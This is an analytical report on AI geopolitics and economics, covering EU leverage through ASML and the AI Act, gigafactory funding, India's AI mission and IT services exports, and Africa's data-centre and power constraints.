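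Acemoglu took his inputs from studies of earlier systems, and AI can now do much more. But larger inputs would still not produce a 7-point gap. If AI affected half of all tasks, companies automated half of those, and costs fell by 30%, productivity would rise by 7.5% over the decade, or about 0.7 points a year. Much faster growth would have to come from things his calculation leaves out, such as quicker scientific research or robots building more robots.

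Activity in software, where AI is most useful, rose sharply in early 2026. Developers uploaded code to GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting platform, 380 million times in the first quarter, 78% more than a year earlier, and new projects rose by 45%. These figures again come from a vendor, and they measure activity rather than value, since AI agents may upload many small changes that nobody needs. The number of American software developers rose by about 4% in the year to March 2026. This suggests that AI was helping developers and had not yet made them unnecessary, so the main assumption of the fast-growth model did not hold even in software.

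In January 2026, the IMF forecast world economic growth of a little over 3%, about the same as in the previous few years. An effect as small as Acemoglu's would not be noticeable in that figure. The forecast doesn't disprove the fast-growth model either, because that model describes an economy after nearly complete automation. It does mean that regions would reach the shares in the table above only if current trends changed, and that poorer regions still have time to prepare.

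### What to measure

The most direct evidence would be growth in output per person in poor and rich countries, adjusted for prices and compared over at least five years. Shorter comparisons would be of little use because shares of world output change slowly. A region that starts with 4% of world output and grows 4 percentage points a year faster than everyone else has only about 4.8% after five years, and an ordinary change in exchange rates could hide that gain.

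Better figures on AI use are needed to judge whether AI will narrow the gap between regions. If use in the South proves to be catching up proportionally with use in the North once China's use is better counted, that would suggest the gap will narrow, especially if businesses pay for AI and use it every day. School results and death rates would be stronger evidence, because they would show whether AI tutors and medical advice benefit millions of people outside small trials.

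One could test the divergence case by comparing what poor countries pay for foreign AI and computing with the extra income they earn from using them. Clothing exports would also give an early warning, since sewing has been hard to automate and countries such as Bangladesh depend on it. If clothing companies moved production back to rich countries while employment in Bangladeshi factories fell, cheap labour would be losing its value. If Bangladesh kept those jobs and its factories used AI to make more complicated goods, it could still catch up much as South Korea and China did.

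## How much weight the European Union can carry

The EU's economy is about as large as China's, but the EU is far behind in AI. To be a third pole and not just a large customer, it would need to be able to refuse a demand from Washington or Beijing and bear the consequences. Its sources of leverage are the machines that print advanced chips, access to its market, and whatever AI capacity it builds.

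### Why chipmakers need ASML

A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer. The smallest feature it can print in one exposure is roughly

feature size = k × wavelength / NA,

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the manufacturing process and is often around 0.3. ASML's best older machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35, which gives about 43 nanometres. Its standard extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and have an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12.

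Without EUV machines, China's SMIC has to print its finest patterns in several passes. Industry insiders say only about 40% of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, so a factory has to process twice as many wafers for the same number of working chips. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers have reached the limit of what their machines can print. However, the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), which favours tighter controls, warns that China could still mass-produce near-frontier chips with DUV machines.

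If ASML stopped shipping EUV machines, factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could keep running the ones they have but would struggle to expand. This makes the machines Europe's best bargaining tool. Europe could hardly use them against the United States, however, because it buys its AI chips from American companies that rely on the same factories. ASML sells almost nothing in Europe (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026), so there is little European production to fall back on.

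### American control over Dutch exports

ASML's machines also contain American technology, including light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign goods that contain or are made with American technology (Bits&Chips, 2023). Washington can therefore require an American licence for a machine that ASML assembles in the Netherlands and sells to China.

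The United States has often got its way without using the rule. In July 2018 American officials reportedly raised the planned sale of an EUV machine to China with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and his government then did not renew the export licence. The Netherlands has blocked such sales since 2019, and in 2023 it extended the block to the most advanced DUV machines. The United States then demanded American licences for two less advanced models because they used American technology. The Dutch government later took over the licensing of these models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*, but kept the restriction.

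A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would go much further by barring ASML from selling most of its remaining DUV machines to China or servicing those already there. This would put up to $9 billion in sales at risk. Allies would have some months to adopt matching rules before the United States imposed its own. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, objected in Washington in June, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that his government formally rejected the bill in November, calling its reach unacceptable.

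The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export controls rather than impose them on one another. But he reportedly also asked trade ministers to be discreet because he feared a hostile American reaction. When European officials complained to the White House, they were told that Congress was responsible. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, drawing on Politico, reports this exchange and adds that the bill would also hurt the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML with optics and lasers. At the start of December 2026, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package. That package has passed every year for half a century, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that it had not yet passed.

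Tighter controls could also weaken Europe's position towards China. China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025 and should provide about 20% in 2026. These sales help pay for the research that keeps ASML ahead. Chinese toolmakers have raised their share of chipmaking equipment sales in China from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter, and a ban would send them more customers.

Under the EU's 2023 anti-coercion law, if a qualified majority of member states finds that a foreign country is coercing the EU, the Commission can respond by restricting exports, among other measures. The Netherlands would therefore not have to face Washington alone. But the United States could retaliate by withholding parts that the Dutch company ASML needs to build its chipmaking machines. Although ASML matters enormously to the balance between the United States and China, the United States has so far made most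 of the important decisions about where ASML's machines may go.

### The AI Act

Europe has more freedom to set rules for its own market. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models (those that can perform many kinds of tasks) to document them, summarise their training data and have a policy for following EU copyright law. A developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train normally also has to test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model.

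OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the EU's code of practice, which explains how to comply with the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Several signatories already had similar safety policies, so their signatures don't show how much the EU changed their practices.

European privacy law provides better evidence. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. ChatGPT returned about a month later with age checks and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. In 2024 Meta postponed training its AI on Europeans' public posts after Irish regulators intervened. Meta went ahead the following year and let people opt out.

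Companies can also respond by keeping products out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with open-weight models that could process images, and Apple delayed its AI features there. A company will generally comply with EU rules if doing so costs less than it earns from European customers. A company that makes €2 billion a year in Europe would accept testing and paperwork that cost €200 million, but it would probably leave if compliance meant delaying every model by six months while rivals elsewhere pulled ahead. The EU can therefore make developers more careful and more open, but it would find it much harder to slow the race between them.

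The EU has already softened part of the law. In July 2026 it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2027 to August 2028. American pressure may have contributed, but European companies had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards were not ready.

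The Trump administration objected to the EU's code of practice and threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules it considered unfair to American companies. In December 2025 its trade office named the French AI company Mistral among European firms that could face restrictions in retaliation, and the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed digital regulation, from entering the United States. These threats mostly concerned rules for online platforms. The duties for general-purpose AI models stayed in force, so the EU has not given way entirely. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed what large American companies do, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management".

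### Gigafactories and Mistral

Europe's main attempt to build that capability is InvestAI, which the Commission announced in February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for AI gigafactories, large data centres for training and running advanced models. On 30 July 2026 the Commission opened a tender for up to seven gigafactories, with at most €10 billion of public money. The EU is to provide half (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*), and the member states are to at least match its contribution.

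| Maximum EU funding | Up to four smaller sites | Up to three larger sites | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | €100 million each | €200 million each | €1 billion |
| Second phase | €400 million each | €800 million each | €4 billion |

Only the first phase of the AI gigafactory programme has firm EU funding. The €4 billion for the second depends on the next long-term EU budget, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. Public bodies will promise to buy computing time rather than pay for construction in advance. The EU's purchases can cover up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must at least match this, which brings the planned public share to 34%. For a site costing €4.5 billion, including €3 billion for computing equipment, the public contribution would be about €1 billion, or 23% of the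 total.

With the €20 billion the Commission hopes to attract from private investors, the programme comes to €30 billion, or about $35 billion. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, though not all of it on AI. At that rate, they would spend the whole European amount in under three weeks, and the €1 billion of firm EU money in about 15 hours. Most of the European money is not yet certain.

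The gigafactories could still make a visible difference within Europe. By the second phase, each smaller site must have three times as many advanced AI processors as Europe's most powerful existing "AI factory", and each larger site at least four times as many, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. If the benchmark is the German supercomputer JUPITER, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, the seven sites would need at least 576,000 processors in total. JUPITER ranks among the world's ten most powerful systems, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), but the ranking is a poor guide to AI capacity because it is based on scientific calculations and leaves out many private AI clusters.

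Demand for so much capacity is less certain. Potential bidders doubt that many European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. The tender calls for an even split between training models and running them, but industry experts put current demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running.

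The Commission's answer is to allow large foreign cloud companies as early customers. The services these companies offer their own users from the sites may be exempt from the general sovereignty conditions. Open Future objects that the programme should reduce these companies' dominance. Bidders must still explain how they would find a wider range of European customers over time.

The processors will probably be American as well. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help bidders get hardware. It hopes guaranteed demand will eventually encourage companies to design and make AI processors in Europe. Until then, the United States could block upgrades.

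Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, now also hosts other companies' models and sells computing capacity in Europe. Brookings considers this France's most important contribution to European AI, but notes that Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. In 2025 Mistral gained a wealthy European backer when ASML invested €1.3 billion and became its largest shareholder, though the sum was small by American standards.

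A serious attempt to catch up would cost far more. Keynes mentions a figure of roughly €800 billion over three years to build a frontier model in Europe and treats the idea as a fantasy. That is about €267 billion a year, more than the EU's annual budget.

### Budgets, sites and electricity

The EU could afford to spend more, but its members would have to agree. The long-term budget needs unanimity, and new EU revenue also needs ratification in every member state. The EU starts repaying its pandemic borrowing in 2028, when the second phase of the gigafactories would need money. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen estimated in November 2026 that "tech sovereignty" would take at least €500 billion of investment and promised a proposal on financing. EU leaders had just held their first in-depth discussion of AI and plan to return to it in February 2027, according to The Brussels Times'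 *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

Governments also compete to host the data centres. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that the Commission expected four or five expressions of interest in the gigafactories and received 77, for 60 locations. There are at most seven to award. Funding only a few of the best sites would disappoint most governments, but spreading the money widely would leave each site smaller. Brookings sees the same rivalry over whose AI company should lead and who should pay for it.

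The tender is already behind schedule. Applications were due on 12 November 2026, but member states asked for more time to arrange money and contracts. DN's *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* reports that national parliaments also have to approve some of the spending. The deadline for larger sites moved to 3 December and then to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, and the deadline for smaller sites moved to February 2027. A site can take up to 18 months to open after its contract is signed, so even the first sites are unlikely to operate before mid-2028.

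České Radiokomunikace is already building a data centre near Prague that it plans to run with or without EU support, as e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování* reports. The project would add to European capacity, but it also suggests that some public money may go to projects that companies would have built anyway.

Private capital is scarcer in the European Union than in the United States, where AI companies raised about nine times as much in 2025 as those in all of Europe. European savers keep more of their money in bank deposits, and investors face rules that differ from country to country. Successful young companies that need hundreds of millions of euros to expand often have to turn to American investors.

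Expensive electricity is another handicap, though perhaps a small one for data centres. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, found in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that companies in the EU paid two to three times as much for power as American ones. Suppose the difference is €80 per megawatt-hour. Power for a data centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts would then cost about €70 million more a year. If the data centre cost €4 billion and lasted five years, this would add less than 10% to its yearly cost. Waiting several years for a grid connection could do more harm, because chips and models would improve in the meantime.

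### Gaining from AI without leading

Europe could become much richer from AI without building the best models. It has large car, aircraft, drug and engineering companies, with skilled workers and decades of production data. Von der Leyen reported that 37% of businesses in the EU, and 66% in Finland, used AI in 2025. She has appointed an envoy for industrial AI. Keynes argues that the AI boom is already visible in European economic data.

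Europe keeps more of the gain from American AI when it has good alternatives. Suppose an American system would raise a German manufacturer's annual profits by €100 million before fees, and a free open-weight model would raise them by €80 million. The American supplier could charge at most about €20 million a year more than the cost of running the open model before the manufacturer would switch. If the frontier moved ahead and the open model came to be worth only €30 million to the manufacturer, that premium could rise to €70 million. Competition between American suppliers would also hold the price down.

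Switching suppliers gets harder over time, however. Brookings warns that factories will accumulate data inside foreign systems and workers will learn skills that apply to only one platform. A manufacturer could then stay with an expensive supplier even if a good alternative exists. Using AI in industry can keep Europe rich, but it gives the EU independent weight only if companies can change suppliers without stopping production.

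### Joining Pax Silica

In June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, despite France's opposition. The decision showed that the EU is unsure how independent it wants to be. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Euronews as reporting that French critics saw an attempt to "colonize Europe". Global Times has an interest in publicising such disagreements, but the objection did have support in France. *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, infoLibre's translation of an article from the French news site Mediapart, argues that membership contradicts Europe's promises of digital sovereignty and confirms its place on the technological periphery of the United States.

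The Commission confirmed on 25 June that the EU had joined Pax Silica, a few days after the Netherlands did, according to CNA's *EU joins US-led 'Pax Silica' on securing AI, chip supply chains*. The American order barring foreigners from Claude Fable 5 was still in force. A Dutch minister had been in Washington that week to protest against the MATCH Act, which advanced despite EU and Dutch membership.

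The case for joining is that Europe also has to protect itself from China, whose rare earth restrictions stopped some European car production in 2025. The declaration is not legally binding, so the EU formally gave up little. Membership could constrain it more in practice if Washington treated joining as a promise of loyalty. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, which may never have been sent, warning members against joining "duplicative" initiatives with conflicting expectations. The wording is broad enough to cover a technology coalition between Europe, Japan and South Korea.

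### Signs of independent weight

The clearest sign of the EU's weight would be a dispute in which it got its way against American opposition. If the MATCH Act became law, for example, European governments might win an exemption that left decisions on ASML's exports to the Dutch. Another good test would be a large fine on an American developer under the AI Act. If the Commission kept the fine despite a threat of tariffs, and the developer changed its model worldwide, the European market would clearly carry weight. If the Commission quietly reduced the fine during trade talks, that would suggest the opposite.

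Progress on capacity will be easier to measure. The next EU budget should show by 2028 whether the €4 billion for the gigafactories exists. After they open, the share of their computing time that European companies buy will matter more than the number of sites. A shift towards European processors would be stronger evidence, since it would reduce the American government's power to block upgrades. Europe's best models would also have to stay within a few months of the frontier, or European companies would have to show they could switch quickly between foreign ones. Another sudden cut-off like the one in June 2026 would test this directly, because hospitals and factories would either keep working on other systems or have to wait for the American government to reverse its decision.

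## How much weight India can gain

India has more people than any other country, about half of them under 30, and its colleges produce more than a million engineering graduates a year. Its economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's but is growing several times as fast, with output rising 6 to 8% in most recent years. Even at that pace, India would need about 20 years to double its share of world output, and would still have less than half of China's present share. To raise its share faster, it would need AI to make its workers much more productive without destroying the market for the software and office services it sells abroad.

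### Identity, payments and a chatbot for farmers

Nearly every Indian adult has an Aadhaar number, a digital identity tied to fingerprints and iris scans. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets people send money instantly between banks by phone, and by late 2025 it carried more than 20 billion payments a month. With these two systems, an AI service can confirm a user's identity remotely and pay or charge them a few rupees at almost no cost.

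Kisan e-Mitra, a government chatbot, already works this way. India pays about 97 million farmers ₹6,000 a year (about $65) through a scheme called PM-KISAN, straight into bank accounts linked to their Aadhaar numbers. A farmer whose payment hasn't arrived can ask the chatbot why, by voice, in any of 11 languages. The agriculture ministry reported in 2025 that the chatbot handled over 20,000 questions a day and had answered more than 9.5 million since 2023. That daily rate amounts to only about one question a year for every 13 farmers in the scheme, and explaining a late payment doesn't improve the harvest. The chatbot could also give advice on pests or prices, which would be worth more.

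Foreign companies can use these public systems too. PhonePe, which Walmart controls, and Google Pay handle most UPI payments. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave many Indians free access to paid AI plans. Hundreds of millions of Indians could therefore benefit from AI services that run on American models, but this would make India more exposed to decisions made in Washington.

### Processors and home-made models

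In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.1 billion) over five years, roughly a tenth of the public money on offer for the EU's gigafactories. According to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026), 44% of the budget is for computing power, 19% for models and 2% for datasets. Private companies supply the processors and the state subsidises the rent, which comes to about 72 cents an hour.

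The mission originally aimed for 10,000 processors. It had 38,000 by February 2026, when the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised 20,000 more within about six months, according to ServerNews' *Власти Индии закупят ещё 20 тыс. ускорителей NVIDIA*. By June it had over 45,000. Leading AI laboratories each have hundreds of thousands, and some have over a million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*.

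India has had more trouble finding users for its processors. By August the government had granted 237 projects a total of 9.3 million processor-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Running day and night, 45,000 processors could supply that in under nine days. The total may leave out time reserved for companies training large models, but it fits Rhodium Group's finding that most of India's domestic compute is idle. The suppliers are now likely to offer capacity to companies abroad, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

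*Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) argues that the government should spend more on data, because chips get cheaper without Indian subsidies and India's real advantage is its hundreds of languages. This is persuasive while chips sit unused, but would be less so if the United States restricted sales, since falling prices don't help a buyer who can't get a licence.

Indian companies have trained several models from scratch, but they are small by frontier standards. One of the newest is Soket AI's EKA-1, which has 26 billion parameters and learned from 7.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so EKA-1 needed at most

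6 × 26 billion × 7.5 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a fiftieth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-5. Roughly 750 Nvidia H100s could do it in about six weeks. India has enough processors for much larger models, but they are spread among 15 suppliers, which makes a large training run difficult.

In February 2026, Sarvam AI released a bigger model, with 105 billion parameters. The company claimed that the model beat DeepSeek's R1, then 13 months old, on most benchmarks. If so, it was at most about a year behind the best Chinese models on those tests. But companies choose their own comparisons, and the model might be further behind on independent tests, as DeepSeek V4 Pro was on CAISI's.

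Small models can still be useful to an army because they run on its own machines without an internet connection. In November 2026 the Indian government was considering asking the defence and aerospace industries to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). This would protect those industries if the United States cut off access to its models, but they would have to use weaker AI.

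### Foreign data centres and chip plants

Foreign companies plan to spend far more on computing in India than the government does. In October 2025 Google promised $15 billion over five years for an AI data centre hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. In December Microsoft promised $17.5 billion over four years, and Amazon $35 billion by 2030, though Amazon's figure covers all its Indian businesses. The three pledges add up to about 60 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget.

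The table separates what India has from what it expects. TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) is the source for the chip plants already producing.

| | Running or delivered | Planned or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised processors | Over 45,000 (June 2026) | 58,000, going by Vaishnaw's promise |
| Models under the IndiaAI Mission | Four launched in February 2026, three more since | 20 proposals chosen for support |
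| AI in public institutions | 20 systems in use | 62 prototypes built |
| Chip plants | One in commercial production, three in pilot production (March 2026) | 12 approved |
| Google, Microsoft and Amazon | Ordinary cloud data centres in several cities | $67.5 billion of investment |

Despite all this, India will depend on foreign chips for some time. The factory that Tata Electronics is building in Gujarat will make chips at 28 nanometres and above, several generations behind those that train AI. Engineers in India help design the most advanced chips, but mostly for foreign companies that have them made in Taiwan.

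### What AI could do to service exports

Indian companies write software, run computer systems and process paperwork for clients around the world. The industry accounts for nearly 7% of India's GDP, and almost 60% of its exports go to the United States, according to *India's Technology Services* (2026), a plan by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. India imports far more goods than it exports, and the industry's exports help pay for the difference.

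The industry association Nasscom published the estimates below in February 2026. They come from its *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) and from coverage in Business Standard and in Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*.

| Technology industry | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 | Change |
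|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $297 billion | $315 billion | +6.1% |
| Exports | $233 billion | $246 billion | +5.6% |
| Workforce | 5.8 million | 5.95 million | +2.3% |
| Net new jobs | 133,000 | 135,000 | +1.5% |

Nasscom originally put revenue for the first of these years at $283 billion, so comparing its two announcements would wrongly suggest growth of over 11%.

Part of the danger is that many of the companies bill by the hour. Suppose a client pays $30 an hour for 1,000 hours of software testing. If AI halves the hours and the client gets the whole saving, the bill falls from $30,000 to $15,000. The Indian company now needs twice as many projects to earn the same revenue. If lower prices lead clients to order only 50% more work, its revenue falls by a quarter.

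Optimists expect clients to order much more work from Indian IT companies, and to need help installing AI in their businesses. Nasscom estimates that AI work brought in $10–12 billion in the year to March 2026, about 3 to 4% of the industry's revenue. At Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest company, AI now contributes over 10% of revenue. The top five companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 a year earlier, according to Rediff's *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (2026). But the increase looks better than it is, partly because TCS was laying off nearly 20,000 people around the time of the earlier figure.

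Pessimists can point to pressure on prices in India's IT industry. In October 2026 Infosys cut its forecast for annual revenue growth from 1.5–3% to 1–2% because clients wanted lower prices and a share of the productivity gains, according to Mint's *IT stocks Q2 results analysis*. HCLTech, however, raised the bottom of its forecast range from 1% to 2.5%. A report covered in IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026) forecasts a broader recovery only in the financial year that starts in April 2027. The jobs disappearing are mostly in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support, and are often held by people with five to 12 years of experience.

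Infosys's results allow a rough check on both views. AI made up 10.5% of its revenue in the September quarter, after growing by 29% in three months. Total revenue grew by only 1.2%, excluding currency effects, so revenue from everything else must have shrunk by a little over 1%. Some of the AI revenue may be old work under a new name, which would make both the growth and the decline smaller. Either way, the gains from AI exceeded the losses elsewhere by only about 1% of total revenue.

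The industry as a whole is still growing, but more slowly. NITI Aayog puts its annual growth at 4 to 5%, compared with 11 to 13% during the pandemic, and attributes the slowdown to the world economy and competition as well as AI. On current trends, it expects revenue in 2035 to fall $250–300 billion short of the government's goal of $750–850 billion. The industry employs only about 1% of Indian workers. But if its exports fell by a quarter, India would lose about $60 billion a year, or 1.5% of its output, and would find it harder to pay for imported chips and oil. More of its best engineers might also leave.

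### Dealing with Washington and Beijing

India wants good relations with as many AI suppliers as possible. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration calling for wider access to AI. The United States had refused to sign the declaration at the previous summit, in Paris. The New Delhi declaration was voluntary, so neither superpower had to change its policy to support it.

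On 20 February, during the same summit, India joined Pax Silica. The United States had left India out when it launched the partnership two months earlier, amid trade tensions between the two countries, according to Financial Express' *India-US sign Pax Silica declaration*. Vaishnaw hopes that membership will help India build a chip industry. In a trade framework agreed around the same time, India also said it intended to buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, minerals and technology, including AI chips, over five years.

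India moved closer to the United States on 15 November, when the two countries and eight others signed the San Francisco Declaration. The text, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), describes protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure as a shared task and sets up working groups. It names no penalties and leaves each country to enforce its own policies. But the signatories want a joint list of technologies to protect, according to The Tribune's *India joins US-led declaration to safeguard AI supply chains*. If the United States later required chip buyers to follow that list, India would have less freedom to work with China or Russia.

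India has stayed out of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa and Pakistan, founded in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026). An opinion article, The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), warns that India could become isolated as others write the rules, just as it prepares to host a summit of BRICS, whose members also include Russia, Brazil, South Africa and China. But India has strong reasons for caution, because Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another on their disputed border in 2020 and China supplies most of Pakistan's imported weapons.

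The June 2026 cut-off of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed the risk of relying on the United States. A week earlier, TCS had announced a partnership with Anthropic that included 50,000 Claude licences (Das and Aryan, 2026, *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*). Anthropic's older models kept working, so TCS probably lost little. Cybersecurity companies that had planned products around Mythos 5 had more to lose. A senior Indian official said the government would raise the matter through diplomatic channels, but left companies to deal with any lost revenue.

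Some Indians responded by calling for a national AI fund of $5 billion a year, according to Stan's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026). That would be about 20 times the IndiaAI Mission's average annual budget. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, thought the government had better uses for the tens of billions of dollars that frontier models would require. He wanted Indian organisations to adopt smaller open models, including Chinese ones, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026). Others, including the Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani, want India to concentrate on applications, Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models* reports. Building applications is much cheaper than building a frontier model but, as in Europe, it gives independence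 only if the applications can switch models quickly.

### A steadying influence or a prize

A large country that refuses to join either side can steady the balance between two rivals, because neither has to fear that the other will gain its support. India's refusal would not currently steady the balance between the United States and China much, because India has too little economic output and compute to give either a decisive advantage by joining it.

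The United States and China both care more about what India may become than about what it is now. For the United States, India could be a huge market, a source of engineers and a place to manufacture goods outside China. Chinese leaders might worry about a neighbour full of American data centres, especially if the American armed forces began to use them. India's size and nuclear weapons make it hard to coerce militarily, so the two would probably compete for it mainly with chips, investment and trade. The competition would be more dangerous if India seemed about to commit fully to one side, because the other would have a reason to act before India did so.

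India probably steadies relations a little by working with the United States without becoming its military ally. But it may not be free to keep doing so, because the United States buys most of its service exports and controls most of the advanced chips it needs. If Washington required India to give up Chinese open-weight models in exchange for those chips, refusing could be very expensive.

### What a pole would look like

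India would need much more compute to withstand that kind of pressure. If world compute keeps growing at its recent pace, India's would have to grow almost fourfold a year to raise its share from 1.6% to 4% in five years. That compute would also have to be in use and not entirely under foreign control. Service exports growing by 10% a year, about the rate NITI Aayog thinks the 2035 goal requires, would help pay for it. Such growth would also show that Indian companies had found enough new work to replace what they lost to AI.

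Indian models would need to do well enough on independent tests for banks and hospitals to switch to them in an emergency, but they would not need to lead the world. Public services like Kisan e-Mitra would need to answer millions of questions a day without depending on one foreign supplier. The hardest test would come if Washington told India to choose between American chips and Chinese models. By continuing to use both, India would show the independence expected of a pole.

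## How much weight African states can gain

Africa has 54 governments, and some are much better prepared for AI than others. No African government could bargain with the United States or China as an equal, but several control resources that other regions want, such as cobalt or sites for data centres, and each has a vote at the United Nations. They would gain influence if they could trade these for chips, electricity and skills on better terms than they do now.

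### Five unequal starting points

The population, electricity and internet figures below are rounded estimates for 2023 to 2025 from the UN, the World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

| | Nigeria | Kenya | South Africa | Egypt | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 237 million | 57 million | 65 million | 118 million | 15 million |
| People with electricity | about 60% | about 75% | nearly 90% | nearly all | just over 60% |
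| People using the internet | about 40% | a third to a half | about 75% | about 80% | about a third |
| Data centres | Second-largest market | Large geothermal site planned since 2024 | Largest market | First AI data centre launched in 2026 | A few small sites |
| AI policy | Draft strategy, 2024 | Strategy for 2025–2030 | Policy framework, 2024 | Second strategy, for 2025–2030 | National policy, 2023 |

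South Africa has 55 data centres, according to *Africa’s data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (Mzekandaba, 2026). South Africa and Nigeria together have over 70% of the continent's working capacity, but Morocco has more than 60% of the capacity that companies plan to add, according to a market-research database, *Africa Colocation Data Center Portfolio Analysis Report 2026* (2026).

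Access to electricity is of little use if the supply keeps failing. Nigeria's grid usually delivers 4 to 5 gigawatts to its 237 million people, while South Africa's delivers over 20 gigawatts to 65 million. Data centres in countries like Nigeria often need backup generators that can run for long periods, according to Zawya's *Africa Data Centre Market 2026*, which makes them more expensive to build and operate. Governments can also write AI policies much faster than they can build infrastructure. Rwanda had an AI policy before most larger African countries did, yet only about a third of Rwandans are online.

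### Power, prices and languages

Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people and 0.6% of its data-centre capacity. Kapitalis' *Data centers* (2026), which reports on a study by the Africa Data Centres Association, puts working capacity at 360 megawatts, with another 238 under construction and 656 planned. Building all of it would more than triple Africa's capacity, to about 1.25 gigawatts, but its share would stay at 0.6% because other regions are expanding just as fast. Dylan Patel estimates that Malaysia added more than twice Africa's new total in a few years.

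Outside South Africa, data centres are on average only about a third full, so buildings are not the main shortage. The association considers power the biggest obstacle to new sites, and in some cities up to a quarter of the electricity is lost on the way to customers. About 600 million Africans still lack a reliable electricity supply, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026).

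Africans who can get online pay a lot for it relative to their incomes. A basic mobile data plan in Africa typically costs about 4% of average monthly income, twice the UN's target maximum of 2%. A year of a $20-a-month chatbot subscription costs about a tenth of Kenya's annual output per person, compared with less than 0.3% of America's. Developers face the same problem on a larger scale. Renting a single Nvidia H100 chip around the clock for a month at $2 an hour costs about $1,460, more than half of Kenya's annual output per person.

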